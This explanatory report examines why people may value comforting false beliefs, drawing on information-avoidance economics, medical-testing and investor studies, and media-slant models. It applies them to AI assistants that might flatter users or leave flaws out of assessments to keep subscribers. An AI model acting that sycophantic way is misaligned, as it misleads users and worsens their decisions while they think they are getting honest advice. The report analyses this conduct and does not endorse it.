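# Market demand for comforting falsehoods and its pull on AI assistants

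## Why a comforting false belief can be worth paying for

Economists usually value a belief for the decisions it leads to, so they treat an accurate belief as worth more than an inaccurate one. But some beliefs are also more pleasant to hold than others. Someone who thinks that her savings are safe and her novel is good takes comfort in thinking so, whether or not she is right. If people value beliefs for this comfort, some may pay for sources of information that don't challenge those beliefs, and a company may profit from supplying such sources.

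Companies sell subscriptions to many AI assistants, which are programs, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that answer questions and give advice in conversation. An assistant that praises a weak business plan may please its user more than one that lists the flaws, and a pleased user may renew. Whether users renew for this reason depends on how much they will give up for comfort and whether they notice that they are being comforted.

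In this report, belief-based utility is the satisfaction or distress from holding a belief, apart from any decision the belief informs. A comforting falsehood is a claim, or a one-sided selection of facts, that leaves someone with a more pleasant but less accurate belief.

### Why free information should never hurt

Suppose one person has a single decision to make and is given a relevant fact for free. She can still do whatever she would have done without it, so she switches if the fact points to a better choice and otherwise carries on as before. The fact's value to her is how much it improves her decision, which can be zero but not negative.

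Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017) start their review, *Information Avoidance*, from this result and describe its limits. It holds for someone acting alone, but in a negotiation ignorance can be an advantage. For example, a union leader who has not polled the members cannot reveal how little they would settle for. Something similar can happen within one person, as when a nervous speaker refuses to watch a recording of an earlier talk for fear of losing confidence before the next one.

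People also turn down free medical results that no opponent will ever see, which strategy of that kind does not explain. Golman and colleagues count a refusal as active information avoidance only if the person knows the information exists and would decline it even if it were free, which rules out high fees and ignorance of the offer as explanations. Economists explain such refusals by adding a second term to what a person maximises. She cares about both how well her decisions turn out and what she believes in the meantime.

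### Fear of bad news is not enough

The possibility of bad news does not fully explain why she avoids the news, because it might also be good. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that her plan is sound, and measure her belief by that probability, q = 0.5. If she learns the truth, her belief goes to 1 half the time and to 0 the other half, so on average it stays at 0.5. The same holds for any news and any starting point, provided she is a Bayesian, meaning someone who revises her beliefs as the rules of probability require. She cannot expect news to lower her belief on average, because if she did, she should have lowered it already.

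Whether she has an emotional reason to seek or refuse news depends on the shape of the belief term. If each extra point of probability brings the same extra comfort, the term is linear, the hoped-for gain and the feared loss cancel, and she has no emotional reason to refuse the news. If comfort rises steeply at first and then flattens, the term is concave. Going from 0.5 down to 0 then takes away more comfort than going from 0.5 up to 1 adds, so news lowers her comfort on average. If comfort rises more steeply as the probability increases, the term is convex, and she would enjoy the gamble and seek out news even when it was useless.

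Kőszegi (2003), in *Health anxiety and patient behavior*, gives a reason to expect the curve to be concave. A person with many chances to learn keeps learning while she is on a convex stretch, so she is more likely to stop on a concave one. Bénabou and Tirole (2016), in *Mindful Economics*, treat the shape as an empirical question.

The opposite objection is that concavity explains too much. Anyone with a concave belief term should avoid all news that has no practical use, and people don't. *Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*, by Golman and colleagues, cites an experiment by Eliaz and Schotter in which the same choice was best whatever the facts were, and participants still paid to learn the facts. Curiosity seems to counteract dread. The paper also gives an account that doesn't require a particular curve. It assumes that fresh news draws attention to the belief it concerns, so knowing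 a bad thing hurts more, at least for a while, than suspecting it. Someone who expects unpleasant news then has a reason to put it off even if her comfort is linear in the odds.

### Three ways to model a pleasant belief

The models in this literature differ mainly in how much control they give people over what they believe.

Anticipatory utility is the part of belief-based utility that comes from looking forward to an outcome or dreading it. *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings* (Caplin and Leahy, 2001) extended the standard theory of choice under uncertainty to include such feelings, and Kőszegi applied this framework to patients. In the model, a patient can learn her diagnosis for free before she picks a treatment. Her health next year depends on the diagnosis and is worse if the treatment does not fit it. Her utility today depends on the health she expects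 given what she knows. She starts with correct odds and interprets every result correctly, so she can protect her peace of mind only by avoiding the doctor. She does so when the expected pain of finding out exceeds the harm from choosing a treatment without a diagnosis.

The comparison has sensible consequences. She never avoids a diagnosis if every possible condition is perfectly treatable, because no result would be bad news. She also sees the doctor, however frightened she is, if treating herself without a diagnosis would leave her worse off on average than having the worst possible condition and treating it properly.

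In *Optimal Expectations*, Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) model an agent whose mind chooses the probabilities she believes. She enjoys imagining a future based on those probabilities, then lives through a real one governed by the true probabilities. Her "optimal" beliefs are the ones that give the highest well-being on average over both periods. Too much optimism leads to bad decisions, but a little does almost no harm, because a small error near the best decision hardly matters. If she halves her optimism, the pleasure of anticipation falls by half, while the loss from the mistake falls to about a quarter. Some optimism therefore makes her better off in most cases, and the optimal amount is larger where errors do less harm. She can overrate her chances in a lottery, but not if she holds no ticket. Brunnermeier and Parker describe the process as subconscious, so she is unaware of the bias,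 and nobody in their model can work backwards from her own rosy view to the truth.

Bénabou and Tirole put most weight on beliefs about oneself. A person receives good or bad news, acts on whatever version of it she retains, and eventually learns the truth. In between, she can forget bad news, explain it away or avoid it in the first place. She has an affective motive for doing so, because it is pleasanter to think of oneself as clever and healthy, and a functional one, because confidence helps people stick at long projects and persuade others. The functional motive has no counterpart in the patient's case, and it makes flattery harder to judge, since an inflated view of one's talent may help someone finish a book.

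In all three models, a person protects her own beliefs. An assistant could help her by leaving out bad news that she would otherwise have to avoid or forget.

### A plan that may or may not be sound

For example, a user is thinking of renting a stall at a weekend market. She will make $200 if the plan is sound and lose $300 if it is not, and she thinks the chances are even. Her confidence in the plan is also worth K√q dollars to her while it lasts, where q is the probability she gives to the plan being sound and K is the value of complete confidence. At even odds this is worth 0.707K, and if she is sure the plan is hopeless it is worth nothing.

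With no advice she stays at home, because renting the stall would lose 50 dollars on average, and she keeps her 0.707K of comfort. If an assistant tells her the truth, half the time she learns that the plan is sound, rents the stall and makes 200 dollars, and the rest of the time she stays at home. The truth therefore raises her average earnings by 100 dollars. Her comfort is now K half the time and zero otherwise, so it averages 0.5K, which is 0.207K less than before. She is better off not knowing when that loss exceeds 100 dollars, which happens when K is above about 483 dollars.

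She would avoid the truth only if confidence in the plan were worth more than twice what the plan could earn. But if the stakes were a tenth as large, so that the stall makes 20 dollars or loses 30, and K stayed the same, the truth would be worth 10 dollars and she would avoid it once K passed about 48.

If the truthful assistant is replaced with one that always returns the verdict "sound", what the user gets from it depends on whether she knows this. A sophisticated user discounts the reassurance because she knows the source tends to reassure, while a naive user takes it at face value.

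| Source of advice | Belief afterwards | Comfort | Decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.707K | 0 | 0.707K |
| Truthful assistant | 1 or 0, equally often | 0.5K | 100 | 0.5K + 100 |
| Always "sound", sophisticated user | 0.5 | 0.707K | 0 | 0.707K |
| Always "sound", naive user | 1 | K | −50 | K − 50 |

The sophisticated user learns nothing and might as well have no assistant. The naive user becomes certain, rents the stall every time, and loses 50 dollars on average, but she enjoys full confidence until the outcome arrives. She does better than she would with the truth when K − 50 exceeds 0.5K + 100, which happens when K is above 300. When K is between 300 and 483, flattery serves the naive user better by this measure, while a sophisticated user with identical tastes wants the truth.

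A naive user ends up certain with either assistant, so her comparison includes only the comfort of full belief and of full disbelief. The threshold therefore stays at 300 whether the belief term is concave, linear or convex. Enjoying good news is enough to make her avoid the truth, whereas a sophisticated user avoids it only if she fears bad news more than she enjoys good news.

That result depends partly on the measure, which counts a dollar of comfort the same as a dollar of income and leaves out anyone else who shares the loss. Golman and colleagues regard the pleasure people take in their beliefs as a legitimate part of their welfare, so the measure should include it. But the naive user thought she was getting advice, and she never agreed to pay 50 dollars for a good mood.

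### Who would want to be lied to?

Intuition suggests that even clear-sighted people like a kind critic. Eliaz and Spiegler (2006) tested this mathematically in *Can anticipatory feelings explain anomalous choices of information sources?*, using the example of a doctoral student choosing among three thesis advisers. The objective adviser always tells the truth. The lenient one praises every good thesis and some bad ones. The tough one condemns every bad thesis and some good ones. The student prefers the lenient adviser to the objective one, and the objective one to the tough one.

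They proved that a Bayesian who maximises the average value of her beliefs after hearing the verdict cannot hold that ranking across the whole range of starting beliefs their definition covers. False praise makes praise more frequent but worth less, because the student knows that bad theses get it too. Her wish that the thesis be good does not change the ranking, because her average belief cannot move, and so a plain preference for believing one thing over its opposite adds the same amount to every adviser's value. By the same argument, two newspaper readers who hope for opposite political truths could choose the same paper.

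The market stall is an example of this. If the assistant confirms every sound plan and also approves half of the unsound ones, a sophisticated user who hears "sound" believes there is a two-in-three chance that her plan is sound. On average she gets 0.61K of comfort and 25 dollars from better decisions. Whatever K is, either the plain truth or no advice at all is worth more to her than this assistant's advice.

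A different kind of tact does help her. The assistant could confirm nine in ten sound plans and answer "I have doubts" to the remaining sound plans and all the unsound ones. A user who gets the doubtful answer then puts her chances at 9 per cent instead of zero, which adds a good deal of comfort when comfort falls steeply near zero. Her total is 0.616K + 90, which beats the full truth once K passes about 86 and beats silence until K is near 990. Schweizer and Szech (2018), in *Optimal Revelation of Life-Changing Information*, reach a similar design for medical tests: a good result proves that the patient is healthy, while a bad result leaves room for hope because some healthy people get one too.

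In this example, a sophisticated user who wants comfort wants vagueness about bad news, not false good news, which she would not believe. Demand for outright falsehood has to come from people who take it at face value. Eliaz and Spiegler reach a similar conclusion. They consider several repairs to the theory and find it most reasonable to drop the assumption of Bayesian updating. Their illustration is an agent who treats every signal as fully accurate, as the naive user in the example does.

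How common such people are is a separate question. Someone who rents ten stalls on the advice of an assistant that always approves, and loses money on five, ought to become suspicious. Naivety should last longest where outcomes are slow to appear, hard to interpret or not tracked. Errors in memory may also prolong it. Bénabou and Tirole describe an experiment by Chew, Huang and Xiaojian in which people took part of an IQ test and tried two months later to recall their answers. They were six times as likely to recall getting a wrong answer right as they were to make the opposite mistake. Intelligent people can be naive too. In studies by Kahan and colleagues, the people who did best on tests of reflection and numeracy were more prone than others to explain evidence away on charged subjects such as gun control.

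Bénabou and Tirole also allow the two types to overlap. A person may know that she tends to censor bad news and still be unable to reconstruct what she censored. In the market example, a sophisticated user with a hopeless plan gains some comfort from a worthless verdict of "sound", because it leaves her belief at 0.5 when the truth would have lowered it to zero. A sophisticated user with a good plan is worse off because she cannot get anyone to confirm it.

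The two types of user should also behave differently in the market. A naive user believes both assistants are honest, so she has no reason to pay extra for the flattering one in advance. Her preference appears only after she has used it, in how satisfied she feels and whether she comes back. A sophisticated user who wants less bad news knows this beforehand and could choose it openly, for instance through a setting. A survey that asks people whether they want flattery could therefore find almost no one who does, even while the flattering assistant sold better.

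### Low stakes for the believer

When the stakes in the example fell by a factor of ten, so did the price at which comfort won. More generally, demand for comfort should be strongest where a person has little stake in being right. Brunnermeier and Parker reach the same prediction by a different argument. In their model, beliefs drift furthest from the truth where mistakes do the least harm. In the market example, the user should rent the stall only if q is above 0.6. Her confidence could rise from 0.5 to 0.59, which would make her feel better, and she still wouldn't rent it.

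Political opinion is the usual example. One vote almost never decides an election, so a mistaken view does the voter almost no harm, though it can harm the country when millions share it. Bénabou and Tirole accept this logic but point out that the personal harm need not be so small, because political convictions also affect how other people treat us and how we see ourselves. If the same reasoning applies to AI assistants, people should want accuracy about a tax return, where an error brings a penalty, but tolerate more flattery about a poem or about who was right in a quarrel that is already over.

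The word "small" needs care because Kőszegi has a result that seems to conflict with this claim. A patient in that model may avoid serious news but will almost never avoid small news. If a diagnosis can move her beliefs only slightly, the curve is practically straight over that range and the emotional harm nearly vanishes, while a better choice of treatment is still worth having. The two claims are compatible if we separate how far the news could move a belief from how much the person's decisions depend on it. Comfort is most likely to outweigh accuracy when the first is large and the second is small. Both are large for a cancer diagnosis, so we can't predict from the theory alone what people will do about it.

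A person can also have a stake in the outcome but little stake in accuracy. Bénabou and Tirole show that someone who has sunk money or years into something she cannot easily sell has more reason to deceive herself about its value. That kind of stake raises K. A founder who has put everything into a company and can no longer get out may want reassurance more than the user who is still deciding whether to rent a stall, even though the founder has far more at stake.

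### Agreement, warmth and falsehood

Sycophancy, in an AI system, is a tendency to agree with, validate or flatter its user beyond what the evidence supports. An assistant should still agree with a user who correctly thinks her plan is sound. Judging whether its agreement is sycophantic requires some independent knowledge of the plan, and many of the questions people bring to assistants have no established answer to check against.

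Agreement, warmth and falsehood are easy to confuse. Agreement means that the answer matches what the user already thinks, and such an answer can be accurate. Warmth is about tone. An assistant can give a user with a hopeless market stall a kind answer ("you have clearly put work into this, and I think it will lose money") without making her estimate of the odds less accurate. Falsehood is about what she ends up believing. An assistant can mislead her with true statements alone, for example by describing the crowds at the market and omitting the rent.

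Warmth, agreement and comforting falsehoods often occur together, so they are hard to tell apart in data. If users rate a friendlier, more approving and less accurate answer above its rival, the ratings do not show which of those features they liked. An answer can be warm without being less accurate, so a taste for warmth gives a company no reason to mislead anyone. Neither does a taste for agreement among people who are mostly right. A preference for agreeable answers counts as demand for comforting falsehoods only if it persists when those answers are wrong.

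For that reason the same four questions apply to every case that follows, from genetic tests to companion chatbots.

1. *Was the content false, or only agreeable?* Many studies measure approval or tone and never establish what the right answer was.
2. *Did people know what they were getting?* A user who asks for encouragement and gets it is in a different position from one who asked for an assessment. The example also suggests that false reassurance has little to offer anyone who sees through it.
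3. *What did they give up for it?* The best evidence is willingness to pay, the most money or other measured sacrifice that a person will make to get something. A high rating costs the person who gives it nothing, so it is weak evidence of K.
4. *What did the supplier gain?* Users can enjoy flattery without its being worth anything to the company. The pull on the supplier is real only if the user's pleasure reaches something the company earns or tracks, such as subscriptions, or retention, the share of users who come back or renew in a given period.

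## Medical tests and investment accounts: people who decline free information

Huntington's disease is a good case for studying how people avoid bad news, because the news is definite, very bad and easy to get. It is an inherited brain disorder that gradually takes away control of movement, thinking and mood. Symptoms usually begin between the ages of 30 and 50, and death follows about 20 years later. There is no cure. The child of an affected parent has a 50 per cent chance of inheriting the faulty gene, and everyone who inherits it eventually falls ill. Since 1993, people at risk have been able to find out from a blood test whether they carry it.

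### Ten years without taking the test

Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, used data on 1,001 people at risk in the United States and Canada, none of whom had taken the test when they joined. Between 1999 and 2010, researchers interviewed them about every nine months. They asked participants to rate their chance of carrying the gene from 0 to 100, and recorded events such as pregnancies and retirements. An investigator also examined participants for early signs of the disease and rated their own confidence that it had begun. The participants did not see these ratings.

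About 7 per cent of the people who were unsure of their status took the test during the study, and only about 5 per cent took it before they had any signs or symptoms. The rate is similar among at-risk people in general, so it is probably not low just because the study accepted only untested people, which might have attracted the most reluctant ones.

The untested participants were also too optimistic. Those with few signs of the disease put their chance of carrying the gene at about 40 per cent, not far below the true 50, but estimates hardly rose with more signs. Untested people with signs the investigator considered unmistakable had at least a 99 per cent chance of carrying the gene, but they put it at 52 per cent on average, and 11 per cent of them thought they had no chance of carrying it.

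Ignorance could explain some of this, since early signs are easy to miss and nobody had told the participants what the investigator saw. But a large gap remained after Oster and colleagues adjusted the true risk for how often people who know they carry the gene notice symptoms at each stage. The disease can also cause confusion, but people with mild signs were just as slow to revise their estimates, and confusion alone would not make the errors so consistently optimistic.

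In a given year, people who know they carry the gene are about 5 percentage points more likely to retire than people who know they don't, when the average in the sample is 1.4 per cent, and 16 points more likely to report a major change in their finances. They are also more likely to divorce, to change how they spend their free time and, more surprisingly, to have a pregnancy. People who are unsure behave much like people who know they are healthy, rather than falling in between as one would expect. This is largely true even of those whose symptoms put their risk above 90 per cent.

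The estimates for single outcomes rest on small numbers, and the pregnancy estimate for the highest-risk group is too imprecise to be very informative. The pooled result is more reliable. Averaged over the five kinds of event, known carriers were 10 percentage points more likely to report one in a given year than people who knew they were clear. For unsure people at the highest risk, the difference was 2 points, with a margin of error of about 5. Retirement is a partial exception, because these unsure people did retire somewhat more often. Oster and colleagues published a four-page corrigendum in 2016, which is worth consulting for anyone relying on a particular coefficient.

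This is unusually good evidence that a comforting belief was false, because the clinical signs measure the truth independently. But the participants formed the belief without anyone telling them they were healthy.

### Cost, insurance and the lack of a cure

The laboratory charges $200 to $300 for the test, and the visits to a neurologist and a genetic counsellor that most testing centres require may double the total. Insurance covers it, although many people pay for it themselves, probably to keep the result private. If money or fear of losing insurance were the main obstacle, testing should be much more common in Canada, which has national health care and disability plans, than in the United States. The rates were about 7 per cent in Canada and 5 per cent in the United States. When the participants joined, 20 per cent said the financial cost was an important reason for not testing, and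 8 per cent said the time was. Sixty per cent said they preferred to live with uncertainty. That answer mostly restates the behaviour, but it and the many interviews about the disease make inattention an unlikely explanation.

A positive result is less useful without a cure, but it still has some use because people who get one change their plans. The lack of a cure also makes it harder to explain why participants were more likely to take the test as their symptoms worsened. With a treatable disease, they might have been hoping to start treatment, but little treatment was available for this one.

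Oster and colleagues explain the pattern with the optimal expectations model, in which people settle on beliefs that balance the pleasure of anticipating a good future against the harm from the bad decisions those beliefs cause. They add a test that people can take before settling on their beliefs. People who know their result can no longer believe what they like, and losing that freedom is the main drawback of testing.

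In an example with numbers close to the paper's own, being healthy with suitable plans is worth 1, being ill with suitable plans is worth 0, and having the wrong plans subtracts 0.9 in either case. Anticipating an outcome counts 0.8 times as much as the outcome itself. An untested woman believes she is healthy and plans accordingly. If her true risk is p, the test spares her the wrong plans with probability p, an average gain of 0.9p, but also takes away 0.8p of pleasant anticipation. The test is therefore worth 0.1p to her, or 0.05 at even odds and 0.09 when her risk is 90 per cent. A small nuisance is enough to put her off, but she becomes more willing to test as her risk rises.

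In the standard model, which gives anticipation no weight, the same test is worth 0.45 at even odds and 0.09 at a risk of 90 per cent. It loses value as she grows surer that she is ill, because she is already planning for illness. The model can produce the observed behaviour only if planning for illness when healthy is at least nine times as bad as planning for health when ill. Oster and colleagues asked 300 members of the public whether they would rather retire too early or too late, and have children too early or too late. The answers split evenly on retirement and 57 to 43 on children, showing no sign of such a lopsided preference.

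Some people also take the test when they already know the answer. In a second dataset, 75 per cent of untested people who noticed symptoms went on to have the test. The standard model does not easily explain why someone would refuse a test while it could tell her something and accept it once it can't. Dread could explain this, because by then she has no hope left to protect. But that explanation also assumes that confirmation is useful even when it tells her nothing new, for example as proof in a disability claim.

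The simple version of the model predicts that untested people below a certain risk will be sure they are healthy, but on average they put their chances of carrying the gene at over 40 per cent. Their plans fit the model better than their stated beliefs do. A related model of wishful thinking fits the data almost as well. Kőszegi's model, in which a patient avoids the doctor but interprets every sign correctly, fits less well because it can't explain why people are so wrong about their own symptoms. Procrastination could explain why people put off the test, but not why they think they are healthier than they are.

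### Paying ten dollars not to know

The Huntington's participants could stay ignorant by doing nothing, so their behaviour doesn't show how much they would have paid to avoid knowing. Ganguly and Tasoff measured willingness to pay in *Fantasy and Dread* (2016) by offering students free blood tests for the two types of herpes simplex virus, of which people fear type 2 more. According to WGBH's *Why We Think Ignorance Is Bliss, Even When It Hurts Our Health* (2014), every student had to give blood, so a fear of needles could not explain a refusal. Students who chose a test would get the result in confidence, while those who refused had to pay 10 dollars and then watched their blood go down the sink.

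Five per cent paid to avoid the type 1 result, and about three times as many paid to avoid the type 2 result. Both tests used the same needle and laboratory, and avoiding either result cost 10 dollars, so the main difference was how bad the news could be.

People can have good reasons to refuse a herpes test. Scientific American has reported that the common blood tests are prone to false positives, and US health authorities do not recommend testing most people who have no symptoms, as NCSD's *We Still Haven't Done Enough on Herpes. That's Not Okay* notes. Unreliability alone is no reason to pay 10 dollars to avoid the test, because a student who distrusts the result can ignore it. If she expects to worry about it anyway, she does have a reason to pay, and that reason is again belief-based utility. A positive result may also bring a duty to tell a partner, so a student might pay to avoid that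 conversation rather than the knowledge itself.

The experiment shows that some people will pay to avoid information, but only a minority. About 85 per cent of the students would not give up 10 dollars to avoid even the more frightening result. Those who did pay got no reassurance and left as uncertain as they had come.

In another of Ganguly and Tasoff's experiments, people could pay to learn the outcome of a lottery early, even though knowing it could not help them decide anything. They were more likely to pay when the prize was larger. *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information* (Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2021) likewise found that people seek information more when they expect it to be favourable. A more recent experiment, *Attention and Dread* (2024), found that most participants wanted information sooner, but waiting became more attractive when they could keep their attention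 off unpleasant events in the meantime.

### How common is avoidance?

Many people who don't collect a test result are not strongly avoiding it. Rebecca Thornton's *The Demand for, and Impact of, Learning HIV Status* (2008) describes an experiment in rural Malawi in which people took an HIV test and could later collect the result at a nearby centre. Thornton randomly varied how much people were paid for coming, and offered some nothing. About a third of those offered nothing came, and even the smallest payment doubled that share.

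A very small sum was enough to get most of these people to collect their results, so it seems likelier that many of them had other things to do than that dread had kept them at home. Oster and colleagues instead stress that 20 per cent did not collect their results even though they would have been paid to. That is probably an upper limit on the number who were determined not to know, because some of them may have been ill or away. Even so, it is a substantial minority for a disease where the result matters to other people too.

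The Malawi case is a reason to read the broadest available estimate with caution. *Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance* (Offer, Oglanova and colleagues, 2025) combined 92 studies and six survey datasets, covering 564,497 people in 25 countries. It estimated that 30 per cent avoided medical information or were likely to (95 per cent confidence interval, 27 to 34 per cent).

| Condition | Avoided or likely to avoid | 95% interval |
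|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24% | 13–36% |
| Cancer | 29% | 23–35% |
| HIV | 32% | 25–39% |
| Huntington's disease | 40% | 26–55% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 41% | 2–81% |

Avoidance is highest for the two diseases that doctors cannot cure, which fits the theory. However, the intervals overlap, and the figure for Alzheimer's disease comes from three small studies. Genetic testing rates also fit the theory. Oster and colleagues cite rates of about 60 per cent for breast and ovarian cancer and 40 per cent for colon cancer among people with a family history, compared with less than 10 per cent for Huntington's.

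The 40 per cent figure for Huntington's is far below the roughly 93 per cent of people in another study who never took the test, because the researchers counted different things. Offer and colleagues included people's statements about what they would do, and people are much more willing to take a hypothetical test than a real one. They also included people who stayed away from doctors or failed to return for results, and Thornton's experiment suggests that many of the latter would have returned for a small payment. The 30 per cent figure therefore combines real refusals with stated intentions and cases of inconvenience, so the true share who would refuse a free and effortless answer could be higher for some diseases and lower for others.

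The meta-analysis also weakens the idea that people avoid information only out of dread. Anxiety correlated only weakly with avoidance (0.14, or about 2 per cent of the variation between people), and the individual studies ranged from clearly negative to strongly positive correlations. Perceived stigma (0.36) and feeling overloaded with information (0.26) were better predictors, and people who trusted the medical system avoided less. These correlations come from mostly observational studies, so they don't establish causes. But someone who fears stigma or feels overloaded has little use for a comforting falsehood, and may instead want privacy or less information.

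### Investors who look away

People rarely face medical tests, and it is hard to separate a person's feelings from her circumstances when she has refused only once. Investment accounts give researchers thousands of small decisions to study. An investor can easily check the value of her savings online, and she usually has some idea from the news whether it has risen or fallen.

In *The ostrich effect*, Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009) used the term for investors' tendency to check their accounts less when they expect bad news. They counted daily visits to accounts in Sweden's state pension system and at Vanguard, a large American fund company. When the stock index stood 1 per cent higher relative to its average over the previous four days, visits rose by just over 1 per cent in Sweden and by roughly 5 per cent at Vanguard. In the Swedish data, the link between visits and the index remained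 after allowing for the number of transactions, which suggests that people were not just logging in to trade more when prices were rising. The link between transactions and the index almost disappeared after allowing for visits.

*Financial Attention* (Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2015) followed 100,000 individual retirement accounts at Vanguard through 2007 and 2008. Logins fell by 9.5 per cent the day after a market decline. Over the two years, the median investor logged in on 36 days and traded on one, so most logins had no immediate practical purpose.

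They also looked at weekends, when the markets are closed. An investor who logs in on Saturday and again on Sunday will find the same balance both times. These double visits were more common after a good week, perhaps because people enjoyed seeing the balance again.

Another check looked at investors who held no shares. If people logged in more when markets rose only because extra news coverage reminded them to, these investors should have done so too. Among those with a clear pattern, two thirds instead logged in more when shares had fallen. Their bonds may have been gaining, or they may have enjoyed having stayed out of the market.

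The effect is an average across investors who behaved very differently. Only about 11,000 of the 100,000 investors showed a statistically clear ostrich pattern. Another 2,900 clearly showed the opposite pattern, which is not far above the number expected by chance. For most of the rest, the data are too sparse to tell. The pattern also reversed after the very large market falls of late 2008, when logins rose even though nobody could have expected good news. Once the stakes were high enough, curiosity or the need to decide what to do seems to have outweighed the wish to avoid bad news.

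Some of the investors who avoided checking their accounts may have gained by it. Small investors often sell after a fall and miss the recovery, and those who looked away traded less in falling markets. They also did not need to believe anything false. An investor who hears that the market has fallen, and leaves her account alone until it recovers, can know that she is poorer without knowing exactly how much she has lost.

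### What avoidance implies for assistants

A flattering assistant offers comforting falsehoods, an option none of these people had. They couldn't buy a false negative from a laboratory or choose a fund company that offered a balance that only went up. Someone who would pay 10 dollars to stay uncertain about herpes might pay nothing for a false certificate of health unless, like the naive user with the market stall, she believed it.

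The Huntington's study comes closest to suggesting that some people would believe a comforting falsehood. Participants with unmistakable symptoms still thought they had about an even chance of being healthy, and a doctor who told them the twitching meant nothing might have convinced them easily. The study didn't test this. Under its rules, though, examiners who saw signs of the disease kept quiet about them, and participants continued to attend. An assistant that helps with a business plan without mentioning its flaw would be doing something similar, except that the user may take the silence for approval.

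Medical laboratories and AI assistants also differ in who uses them. People who dread a test result can usually avoid the test, so those who take it mostly want the truth. Some users of an assistant have likewise chosen to ask for a verdict. Others want help with a cover letter or a budget and get an assessment of their prospects along with it. Evidence on avoidance applies more directly to this second group, and it predicts that they would prefer the assessment to be left out.

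If an assistant's users behave like the Vanguard investors in the login data, they will return less often when they expect to hear something unpleasant, and an honest assistant will lose some visits that a flattering one would keep. Vanguard could not win back visits by inflating balances, because balances are on record and customers would eventually try to withdraw the money, but an assistant's opinion of a novel is much harder to check.

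## News outlets that confirm their audience: theory and the Fox News case

News outlets decide which facts to report and how to frame them, so they can compete for customers by telling them what they already believe. In *The Market for News*, Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005) imagine the US government announcing that unemployment has risen from 6.1 to 6.3 per cent, and two papers covering the news without making a false statement. One warns of a recession, leaves out the old rate, quotes a gloomy economist and prints a photograph of people queuing for benefits. The other predicts a turnaround, reports that unemployment inched up by 0.2 points without giving the new rate, and quotes a cheerful stock market strategist.

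Both stories are slanted, meaning that what each source reports differs from what it knows, in the direction of what its audience believes.

### How much slant a reader wants

In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, an outlet learns the facts, summarized by a number d, and reports d + s, where s is the slant. If the subject is the economy, a higher number means better news. Suppose a reader believes the true number is b. She dislikes slant because slanted stories take effort to see through, and this lowers her utility by χs². She also dislikes news that is far from her belief, which lowers her utility by φ(d + s − b)². This second term is a kind of belief-based utility, and φ measures its strength.

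Suppose the economy is flat (d = 0), she thinks it is booming (b = 4), χ = 1 and φ = 3. An honest report costs her 3 × 4² = 48. A report that agrees with her completely needs a slant of 4 and costs her 16. Her favourite report is in between. A little more slant raises the first cost at a rate of 2χs and lowers the second at a rate of 2φ(b − d − s), and the two rates are equal when

s = φ(b − d)/(χ + φ).

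In the example s is 3, so the outlet reports 3 and her total disutility falls to 12. The report is a weighted average of her belief and the facts, with a quarter of the weight on the facts. If φ were zero, she would want no slant. Even a reader with no leaning gets slanted news. If b = 0 and d = 4, the outlet reports 1, because in this model she dislikes changing her mind in any direction.

Slanted news does not necessarily misinform the reader. The outlet announces its rule for slanting before she subscribes, so a sophisticated reader who sees a report of 3 could work out that the true value is 0. Her displeasure depends on what she reads, and the model does not specify what she believes afterwards. The model explains why confirming news sells, but a slanted report becomes a comforting falsehood only for a reader who takes it at face value.

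### Why competition leaves the slant in place

If all readers share one belief, a single outlet picks the slant they like best and charges the most they will pay. When a second outlet enters, the price falls to zero but the slant stays the same, and adding more outlets doesn't change it. If one outlet switched to honest reporting, its reader's disutility would rise from 12 to 48, and she would go to its rival. Mullainathan and Shleifer expect this pattern on subjects where nearly everyone agrees, such as a foreign country that most people distrust.

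When readers' beliefs differ, competing outlets slant in opposite directions. Suppose beliefs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, and χ and φ are both 1. A single outlet that serves everyone slants towards the middle. Two competing outlets slant towards −1.5 and 1.5, which are more extreme than any reader's beliefs. On a day when the facts are neutral, the outlet on the right reports 0.75, although even its most committed reader would prefer 0.5.

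The outlets slant past their most extreme readers to avoid a price war. When they are equally far from the centre, the price each can charge equals the distance between them, which here is 3. If the left-hand outlet moved in to −1, it would win 54 per cent of the readers but could charge only 2.7. If it moved out to −2, it could charge 3.2 but would keep only 46 per cent. Either way it would earn slightly less. A company that owned both outlets would have no rival to avoid and would not go past the most extreme readers, so the slant beyond that point comes from competition.

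Someone who reads both a left-leaning and a right-leaning newspaper can be better informed than someone who reads one moderate paper. Mullainathan and Shleifer assume that outlets slant by leaving out facts, never by inventing them, and that papers with the same leaning leave out the same facts. The left-leaning paper then prints what the right-leaning one omits, so a reader of both gets all the facts, while a second paper with the same leaning adds nothing. Reading both sides also fails if outlets invent things, because the reader then finds a claim in one paper and a denial in the other.

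### Slant from a wish to look reliable

In *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), Gentzkow and Shapiro explain slant without assuming that anyone enjoys it. Readers in their model want only accuracy, but they can't tell which outlets are accurate, so they judge an outlet partly by whether its reports sound plausible.

Suppose a reader thinks a claim is 75 per cent likely to be true. She also thinks an outlet is equally likely to be excellent (always right) or ordinary (right 80 per cent of the time). If the outlet reports that the claim is true, she raises her estimate that it is excellent from 50 to 54 per cent. If the outlet reports that the claim is false, she lowers her estimate to 42 per cent, because an ordinary outlet is more likely than an excellent one to report something she thinks is unlikely.

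If an ordinary outlet's reporters find evidence that the claim is false, the claim is 57 per cent likely to be false, given their error rate and the reader's starting odds. Reporting this would still damage the outlet's reputation, so the outlet is tempted to print what its readers expect.

If readers later learn the truth, they will know that an outlet that got the story wrong isn't excellent. With these numbers, an honest report is better for the outlet's reputation if readers have more than a 60 per cent chance of finding out. Competition helps because a rival may expose the mistake.

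The two theories therefore predict different effects from more competition. Chicago Booth's *Truth in Media* similarly argues that competition can counter distortions that governments or media companies want, but is less clearly able to remove those that consumers want. Data on who reads what cannot easily show which theory is right, because both predict that people will choose outlets that share their views.

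### Fox News after the 2020 election

On the night of 3 November 2020, Fox News projected that Joe Biden had won Arizona, hours before the Associated Press did and days before the other main networks. Fox was the most popular cable news channel in the United States, and its audience was largely conservative. The projection was correct, though Biden won the state by only about 10,500 votes. Donald Trump and many Fox viewers were furious, and some of those viewers switched to Newsmax, a smaller channel that was more willing to question the result. One evening in December, a Newsmax programme drew more viewers aged 25 to 54, the group that matters most to advertisers, than its Fox rival.

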